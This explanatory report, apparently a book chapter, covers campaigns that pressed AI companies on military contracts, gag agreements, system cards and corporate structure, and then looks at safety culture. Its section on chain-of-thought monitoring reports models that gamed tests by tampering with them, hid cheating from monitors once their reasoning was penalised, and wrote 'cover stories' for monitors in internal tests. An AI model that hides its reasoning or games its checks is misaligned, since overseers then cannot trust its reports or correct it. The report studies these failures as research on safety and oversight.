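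Google first offered a smaller concession. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. The protest kept growing, and eventually more than 4,000 employees signed the protest letter, nearly a dozen resigned, and over 700 academics wrote in support. On 1 June, about three months after the contract became public, Greene announced that Google wouldn't renew it.

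Executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but according to The Intercept (2018), Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2% of the $137 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that year. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. The staff had changed what Google did, but the military still got its software because the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

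The second demand produced a broader promise. On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, as well as weapons. *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) added that Google would continue to support the military in other ways, so the staff did not get the complete ban they had requested. The pledge still seems to have had some effect. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications.

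On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI weapons. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that the company cited a need to support the national security of democracies. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some military work. The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, longer than any AI company's safety framework has existed, but Google dropped it once rivals were willing to do military work and the government wanted more of it.

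### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also couldn't tell anyone that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

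The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company was already correcting its paperwork. On 22 May Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some with Altman's signature. The following day OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements and would not cancel their equity.

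OpenAI conceded within six days. The documents made its first explanation hard to believe, and the story was bound to worry the people it was trying to hire, since much of their pay would come as equity. OpenAI also had little to lose by conceding. It gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and carrying it out would have caused a scandal. The concession is harder to reverse than most voluntary commitments, because OpenAI can't easily bind former employees again once it has released them.

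Anthropic then came under similar pressure when a critic wrote on LessWrong that it had also used non-disparagement agreements. A co-founder replied in July 2024 that some past agreements had been unclear and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a more ambitious letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked frontier developers to accept four principles:

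- no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks;
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first principle, and later that year it published its internal policy for raising concerns. No frontier developer announced that it accepted all four principles. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept than the first because it would let an employee decide when a danger justifies publishing company secrets. Campaigners have since sought legal protection for whistleblowers instead of relying on companies to grant it.

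### Late and missing system cards

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, on 16 April 2025, and critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google published a longer version before the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define when a model counts as deployed, because it had called the early release experimental. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

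That November, Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The critics may have influenced that decision, but California's new law was about to make such reports compulsory, so Google had to prepare for it anyway.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. Much of the criticism came from researchers at its competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Rivals have an obvious interest in saying such things, but criticism of this kind is also one of the signs of an industry consensus. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and also published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1.

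The same demand failed against OpenAI that spring. The company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier and so didn't need one. The narrow scope of the White House commitments gave it some basis for this. A card for GPT-4.1 would have taken no more work than one for Grok 4. The difference was that OpenAI could readily argue it had never promised one.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

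OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later, to raise money, created a company that the nonprofit controlled. On 27 December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public mission as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control.

Elon Musk was already suing to stop the change, and California charities, former employees and other campaigners also opposed it. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees, signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated. OpenAI could ignore its critics, but it would struggle to complete the plan if either official went to court to block it.

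On 5 May 2025, just over four months after announcing its restructuring plan, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. This was a much larger concession than publishing a system card. A funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year, so the company had a strong reason to accept whatever terms the attorneys general would approve.

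In the final arrangement, completed that October, the nonprofit holds about 26% of the company and appoints its board. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, which would have sent any profit above a certain level to the nonprofit. The campaigners had therefore kept the nonprofit in formal control but lost much of the financial protection. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a model's release. OpenAI made that commitment to officials who can enforce it, unlike the promises in its Preparedness Framework.

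### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

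Hegseth then declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. But Anthropic gained some public support, and Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store within days of the refusal.

Anthropic's new safety framework, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's demand. Within one week, the company gave up one famous commitment and accepted heavy losses to keep another. It lost one customer, though a very powerful one, by keeping its restrictions on military use, whereas it could have lost its position in the whole industry by pausing. Giving up the restrictions would also have required a new contract, which nobody could have mistaken for an ordinary revision.

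Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the same demand. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Both companies did business with the Pentagon anyway. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms.

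OpenAI did make some changes. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing its own deal, and the reversal led staff to dissent, customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Within days Altman admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the contract appeared to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of the text.

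Google conceded less to its staff. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing its Pentagon deal when news of the negotiations leaked in April, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this language does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses.

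People continued to leave over the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent it, later resigned. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. On 12 November, two British unions asked a government body to order a ballot on recognising them at Google DeepMind, where about 1,000 staff would qualify. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a union official as saying that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company says it acted in good faith. A recognised union would give staff a lasting way to bargain, but so far neither the resignations nor the union request has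 changed the contract.

Courts have split over the two legal designations used to punish Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, other developers will know that they can lose far more than a single contract by keeping a promise the government dislikes.

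### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Google's employees made similar demands eight years apart and got very different results. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers. She also said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it.

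The protest was also much smaller. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018. The 1,000 who signed this time were about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 it had by 2026. Fewer employees may have objected, more may have been afraid to sign, or fewer may have known they could sign.

Google's alternatives had changed as well. In 2018 it could drop Maven and lose only one small contract. By 2026 its main rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic's blacklisting had shown how the Pentagon might punish a company that refused. This is the assurance game again. If OpenAI and xAI had held out with Anthropic, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to punish any of them, and Google's staff could have asked Google to join a group of companies instead of taking the risk almost alone.

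### Which demands succeed?

Campaigners have also asked individual companies to slow down. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that it stop racing to build more powerful AI. He ended the strike after 30 days without a concession. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London, asking only that Demis Hassabis say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers did the same. In January 2026, Hassabis said in an interview that he would support a pause if everyone joined, but he made no commitment, and there is no evidence that the hunger strike persuaded him.

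The table sets these cases beside the others. The time runs from when the issue became public to the first significant concession.

| Target and year | Demand | Main leverage | Time | Concession | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | drop Maven, ban warfare technology | staff, press | 3 months | contract not renewed, weapons pledge | pledge dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | end lifelong gag on former staff | leaked documents, recruitment | 6 days | release from agreements | yes |
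| Frontier developers, 2024 (Right to Warn) | four principles on raising concerns | current and former staff | months | OpenAI published its policy | partly |
| Google, 2025 | model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | earlier promises, press | 3 weeks | short card, then a longer one | yes, later with a law behind it |
| xAI, 2025 | system card for Grok 4 | rivals' researchers, press | 6 weeks | card | yes, for later models such as Grok 4.1 |
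| OpenAI, 2025 | system card for GPT-4.1 | press | – | none | – |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | keep nonprofit control | attorneys general, lawsuit | 4 months | nonprofit kept control | control yes, profit caps no |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 | stop racing, or promise to stop if others do | hunger strikes | – | none | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 | allow all lawful military uses | contract, blacklisting | – | none | – |
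| OpenAI, 2026 | refuse or tighten Pentagon deal | staff, customers | days | promise to renegotiate parts | unclear |
| Google, 2026 | refuse Pentagon deal | staff | – | none | – |

Specific demands that would cost a company little have succeeded more often than expensive ones. Three of the four campaigns that asked one company to publish a document or change its paperwork got what they wanted within six weeks. Of the four that asked a company to give up a contract or a corporate plan, only the campaign against Project Maven won most of what it asked for, and Google later withdrew the accompanying pledge. The demand to slow down AI development won no concessions.

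This comparison can't fully separate how burdensome a demand is from how easy it is to check. A system card takes little effort and anyone can see whether it exists, whereas a slowdown is a heavy burden and outsiders can hardly tell whether it has happened. Two cases help to separate these explanations. The demand for a GPT-4.1 card was specific, easy to meet and easy to check, yet it failed, so those qualities aren't enough if a company can plausibly say that it never promised what was demanded. The campaign over OpenAI's structure won a burdensome concession because two officials had the power to block the deal. Staff and journalists can embarrass a company, but a demand that threatens its business plan seems to need support from someone who can block the plan.

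Even when pressure succeeds, it mostly changes what a company discloses and whom it works for. A researcher who can now criticise OpenAI or read the test results for Grok 4 can warn the public about a dangerous model, but someone else still has to decide not to release it.

### How typical are the famous cases?

Leaving out the Pentagon's campaign, the table shows seven concessions in ten campaigns by staff, campaigners and other critics. This probably overstates how effective protest is, because people tend to remember and write about campaigns that achieved something, and the table omits campaigns nobody reported.

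Research on other industries gives a lower rate. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and found 210 boycotts against them. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that the company gave in to about 22% of them. Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers found the boycotts in articles and press releases, which miss the most obscure ones. But employees took part in many of the AI campaigns, and they can do more damage to a developer than customers who stop buying its products.

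Protests can also hurt a company through its investors. Sociologists examined the share prices of American companies around 342 protests between 1962 and 1990. From twenty days before each protest to five days after it, returns averaged about 1% lower than the market's movements would predict. When the researchers excluded protests that coincided with other major company news, the shortfall was only 0.4%. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower around protests over labour issues than around other protests, and about 5.6 points lower around those over consumer issues. Losses were also larger when protests received more press coverage, but crowd size made no clear difference.

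Those results may help explain why the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was so effective, since it was about how the company treated its workers and drew a lot of press. But OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so the dispute had to threaten the company through recruits, private investors and customers. Google is publicly traded, but the sociologists found that companies lose less from protests when they already get a lot of press. They also counted only protests reported in The New York Times, so their sample, too, leaves out protests that went unnoticed.

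A company's condition also affects whether pressure works. King (2008) found that boycotts were more likely to succeed if they attracted a lot of media attention and the target had already suffered attacks on its reputation and falling sales. OpenAI had just lost its two most prominent safety researchers when the exit agreements became public. Google was in a much stronger position when its staff objected to the Pentagon deal.

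Companies have an easier response to pressure than giving in. McDonnell and King describe how firms under attack dilute the criticism by advertising their good values without mentioning the activists' complaint. Google's behaviour in 2026 closely fits this description. According to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune, the nearest thing to a reply was an internal memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships that never explicitly acknowledged the contract.

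Gestures of this kind can still lead to further changes. In the study of 300 companies, the share with a board committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing reports on the subject rose from almost none to about 26%. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to take such steps. King argues that these steps are usually permanent and create a group of people inside the company who care about the issue. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years. It then adopted a code of conduct and began audits in 1999, and set up a committee two years later.

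A committee or policy seems to last better if someone outside the company can insist on it. OpenAI's safety committee began with a 90-day review, and 17 months later the attorneys general secured its power to halt a release. Google's AI principles also began as a response to protest and created an internal review process, but Google later deleted the part its staff had fought for.

When one company gives in to pressure, it can influence others, but this depends on which company it is. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied how health benefits for employees' same-sex partners spread among the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2005. The first adopters were mostly companies known for giving in to activists, and other companies took little notice. Adoption by companies known for resisting activists was much more persuasive, because it suggested that the practice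 had become normal business. About 40% of the Fortune 500 offered the benefits in 2004 (The Advocate, *More companies green-light domestic-partner benefits*, 2004), and over half did by June 2006 (RetailWire, *Corporate America Extending Benefits to Gay, Lesbian Partners*, 2006).

If AI companies behave similarly, Anthropic's example may have less influence than its leaders hope, because rivals expect Anthropic to adopt safety measures. They learn more about what has become normal from an xAI system card. Campaigners who want evaluators embedded throughout the industry might therefore achieve more by persuading Meta or xAI to admit evaluators than by praising Anthropic for doing so.

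## Can agreement across the industry shape safety culture inside a company?

Agreement among researchers at rival AI companies has changed some of the companies' technical habits, most clearly how they treat the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It has had much less effect on who may stop a release, or on whether staff trust executives to stop one. All of these are part of a company's safety culture, which accident researchers distinguish from the policies it displays.

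### How researchers study safety culture

The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as an organisation chart or a safety framework. Espoused values are what people in the organisation say they believe. Basic assumptions are beliefs they take so much for granted that they rarely mention them. A company can publish a framework, and its chief executive can sincerely say that safety comes first, while everyone there assumes that an announced launch date won't change. Schein thought people learn these assumptions largely from what leaders pay attention to, what they reward and how they act in a crisis.

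James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, asked how an organisation can tell that it is close to one. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he stressed the need for a reporting culture, in which people report their own mistakes and near misses. People will report these only if they expect fair treatment, so the organisation must not punish honest errors, though it can still punish recklessness. Reason also thought that in an emergency the people who know most about the problem should make the decisions, whatever their rank.

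*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986. Engineers had found hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. Each safe flight made further erosion look more normal. Vaughan called this gradual change the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the last launch, some engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted.

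She also described "structural secrecy", in which each specialist sees only their own part of the work and nobody sees how the deviations add up. Zhu considers this as an innocent explanation for silent changes to safety frameworks, since the people who write a changelog may know only about the edits they intended. But structural secrecy doesn't explain why companies are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, a difference that decoupling predicts.

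Small deviations of the kind Vaughan studied also occur at AI companies. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the summary in its model card did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless. The institute's experts also noted that no company had run a trial comparing people with and without help from the flagship model under review, though Anthropic had run a small one on Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Such trials are slow, and Anthropic has given sensible reasons for doubting how much they reveal, but NASA's engineers also had sensible reasons for each flight.

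### Four signs that outsiders can look for

A company with a strong safety culture would let someone who isn't responsible for revenue stop a launch. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, although the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Its experts also found that Meta's framework gives the board no stated power over deployment and that xAI's doesn't define who decides. A launch that an internal committee had stopped would be much better evidence of a strong safety culture than a clear rule, which people might not dare to use.

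How companies treat people who object also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index that have published a whistleblowing policy. A year earlier, the institute had found a full public policy only at OpenAI, which released it after journalists revealed its restrictive exit agreements. The institute also scores the policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, giving 0 where it has no information. The table shows the average scores for five American companies.

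| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protection for reports about AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| How the company investigates reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether it checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The policies are much better at inviting reports than at dealing with them. No company got points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends. Anthropic's policy protects staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators, but it got no points for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

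A good policy also doesn't guarantee that people who speak up are treated well. Meta has obtained a ruling under which a former director faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement. A Google DeepMind engineer has brought an unfair-dismissal claim in Britain, saying the company fired him for protesting against its military work. Google disputes his account. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell whether either dismissal was retaliation, but colleagues who suspect it was may keep quiet. The institute suggests that companies publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it collected on the nine companies includes no such survey.

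Staffing should be easier to measure, but companies disclose little about it. The institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai reported "10+", all working on the immediate safety of its products. Unless a company discloses how many people work on safety and what share of its computing power they get, outsiders can't tell a large safety effort from a long list of small teams.

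Companies publish even less about who gets promoted. It would be useful to know whether people who delayed a product went on to run larger teams as often as people who shipped one on time. Staff can see who gets promoted, and they probably learn more about what the company values from that than from any policy.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

If agreement alone changed companies, the practices with the most support should have spread furthest. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices in the spring of that year, and 51 replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that labs should follow each practice, from −2 (strongly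 disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and no more than about 16% disagreed with any one practice. Seven of the practices each had the support of 98% of respondents. Lab employees, who made up about half of the sample, agreed more strongly than the other groups. Their average score was 1.54, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people in civil society.

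The table shows whether, in 2026, four leading companies followed five of the practices with 98% support. It is based mainly on the institute's index, which includes evidence only up to June.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | yes | yes, with the broadest coverage | yes | yes, but not for manipulation |
| Assess risks before release | yes | yes | yes | yes |
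| Red-team the model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Restrict dangerous uses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Have a third party audit the model | little outside testing | extensive outside testing, no independent audit | outside testing, no formal audit | some outside testing |

A "yes" means only that the company does the thing, however well or badly. xAI does less than any of these four companies. It published no results on whether its model could automate AI research, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to release decisions.

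The companies have thus adopted four of the five practices, but this is weak evidence that agreement caused the change. Schuett and colleagues drew many of their 50 statements from existing lab practices. When the survey went out, labs were already red-teaming their models, assessing risks before release and working on tests for dangerous capabilities. Third-party audits were the exception, since OpenAI had only announced plans to commission them. Three years later, audits were still the practice the companies followed least. Companies pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI said that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

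The vague wording also made agreement easy. "Red-team your models" can mean three days or three months of work, and the researchers suspect that more specific statements would have had less support. Agreement was weaker on practices that would limit a company's freedom. Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model averaged only 0.4, and not releasing models far more capable than any existing one averaged 0.6. Respondents broadly supported pausing if tests found dangerous capabilities, but lab staff supported this less than other respondents did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9. That difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small sample, though one would expect less support from people whose employers would have to pause.

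The researchers also found no public evidence in 2023 that any of the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Respondents supported all three, with average scores of 1.3 to 1.4. The White House accord of 2026 now calls for a board committee and an internal team that checks the company's controls, three years after the labs' own experts supported both.

### What spread along with safety frameworks

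Safety frameworks have spread more visibly than any other practice. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, and twelve companies did by the end of 2025. Similar ideas have reached China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an example framework for developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

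In Schein's terms, frameworks are artefacts, and companies can copy them without copying the practices of the company that wrote them. xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, but the experts raised their grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. Published frameworks are therefore a misleading guide to which of these three companies employ people to work on safety.

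When one company retreats from a commitment, others can also retreat. One of the experts judged that Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Researchers who wanted their own companies to make a firm promise could no longer point to Anthropic's.

### A norm about what models write in their reasoning

Monitoring models' reasoning, a more technical practice, shows agreement affecting engineers' daily work. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use another AI system to read this text and flag signs of trouble. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

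One reason to expect the text to be informative is that a long enough train of thought must pass through it. A language model produces its output one small piece at a time, and for each piece, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To build on a result from its last layers, the model has to write something down and read it back. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, or that it writes down everything relevant.

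Developers can easily ruin this source of evidence. Suppose a model learning to program gets its reward by tampering with the tests that check its code, and mentions this in its reasoning. If the developer penalises such remarks, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that models trained this way learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

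That July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) asked developers to protect the "fragile" opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The paper recommended that developers find ways to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

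Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban on training a model's reasoning directly, because they thought it might sometimes make the model safer. They warned that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its present form could get in the way. They also made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because a company whose customers can read it will want it to look respectable.

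By 2026 the norm was affecting what companies did. OpenAI included tests of monitorability in its system cards and released some of them for others to use. In early May it disclosed that its training had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models it had already released. It corrected the faulty rewards and found no clear evidence of harm. In answer to a question from the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also said that developers should be careful about any training that might teach a model to hide its reasoning. The question offered a principle that companies should disclose such training, but none of the recorded answers endorsed it, including OpenAI's, even though OpenAI disclosed its own accidental grading.

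Google reported an accident of its own in October. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

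If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts rose fourfold, from about 11 in every 100 to about 46 in every 126. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought training was making the model more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the silence. These were only two runs, but the result agrees with OpenAI's earlier one.

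In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Fifteen months earlier, Anca Dragan and 40 others had co-written the position paper that set out this norm, and she was now publicly explaining how her company had broken it by mistake. Reason would have recognised this as a reporting culture, at least for this kind of error.

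### Why this norm could spread

The norm of protecting models' reasoning is unusually easy for a company to follow. Engineers mostly have to leave the reasoning alone, and a company that breaks the norm gains little over its rivals. It also loses a tool it needs for its own work, since engineers read a model's reasoning to find out why training has gone wrong. Unlike a developer in the assurance game, which gets the worst result if it waits alone, a developer that protects its models' reasoning benefits even if no other developer does. Researchers could also test the claim behind the norm, and those who ran the experiments worked at the companies that had to change.

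Breaches are mostly accidents, so an engineer can admit one without accusing anyone of bad faith. An equally frank account of a release that executives had rushed would be much harder to publish.

The position paper was probably only one cause of this. OpenAI's research came first, and some developers would have drawn the same conclusion from it. But the paper showed that senior people at competing companies agreed, which the published experiments alone could not do.

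The norm will be harder to keep if protecting the reasoning means spending more money or giving up capability. Long reasoning costs money to run, so companies have an incentive to reward models for keeping it short. Researchers are also exploring designs in which a model thinks mostly in internal numbers instead of words. If one of those designs proved much more capable, a company that refused to use it would give up a real advantage, and the norm would come under the same competitive pressure as a pause. For such cases, Korbak and colleagues said only that developers might consider whether to proceed, and should document their decision if they deploy the model.

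New models may also make the norm less useful, even if their design doesn't change. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than all current models at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody had noticed because the test for this didn't exist when Google released it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that recent models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning is already casting doubt on this kind of monitoring. The paper proposes training models to write reasoning that monitors can use. This helped in the settings tested, but it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training. The proposal would also complicate the norm, because "train the reasoning only in ways that make it more revealing" is harder to remember than "leave the reasoning alone" and easier to bend.

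### What do resignations and dissent reveal?

Agreement on technical practice has not prevented serious mistrust between safety staff and executives. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes" had suffered for the sake of products, and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to do similar research.

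Others have left since. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it. The company disbanded his team. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led the research on the filters that protect Claude against misuse for weapons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society.

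These statements are useful evidence because the people who made them knew the companies well and often gave up money or influence by leaving. But they describe different problems. Leike criticised one company's priorities, whereas Brundage and Adler worried about the whole industry, and Brundage also wanted more freedom to publish. Nobody has compared resignation rates for safety researchers and other staff. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but its experts disagreed about whether that counted in the companies' favour, since staff who fear the consequences may never speak up.

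The most recent evidence comes from people who have stayed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models seemed to hide their reasoning or to write a "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People who knew what a release could lead to feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

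An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in pretraining. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and its pause on releases. Its staff's concerns may have contributed to the decision, but there is no public record of how the company made it.

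Two dozen sources are a tiny share of the two companies' many thousands of workers, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. The article is therefore better evidence of a serious dispute than of how many people are on each side. It also suggests a weakness in the companies' reporting cultures, because people who trusted their managers to act on a warning would have had less reason to take it to Axios.

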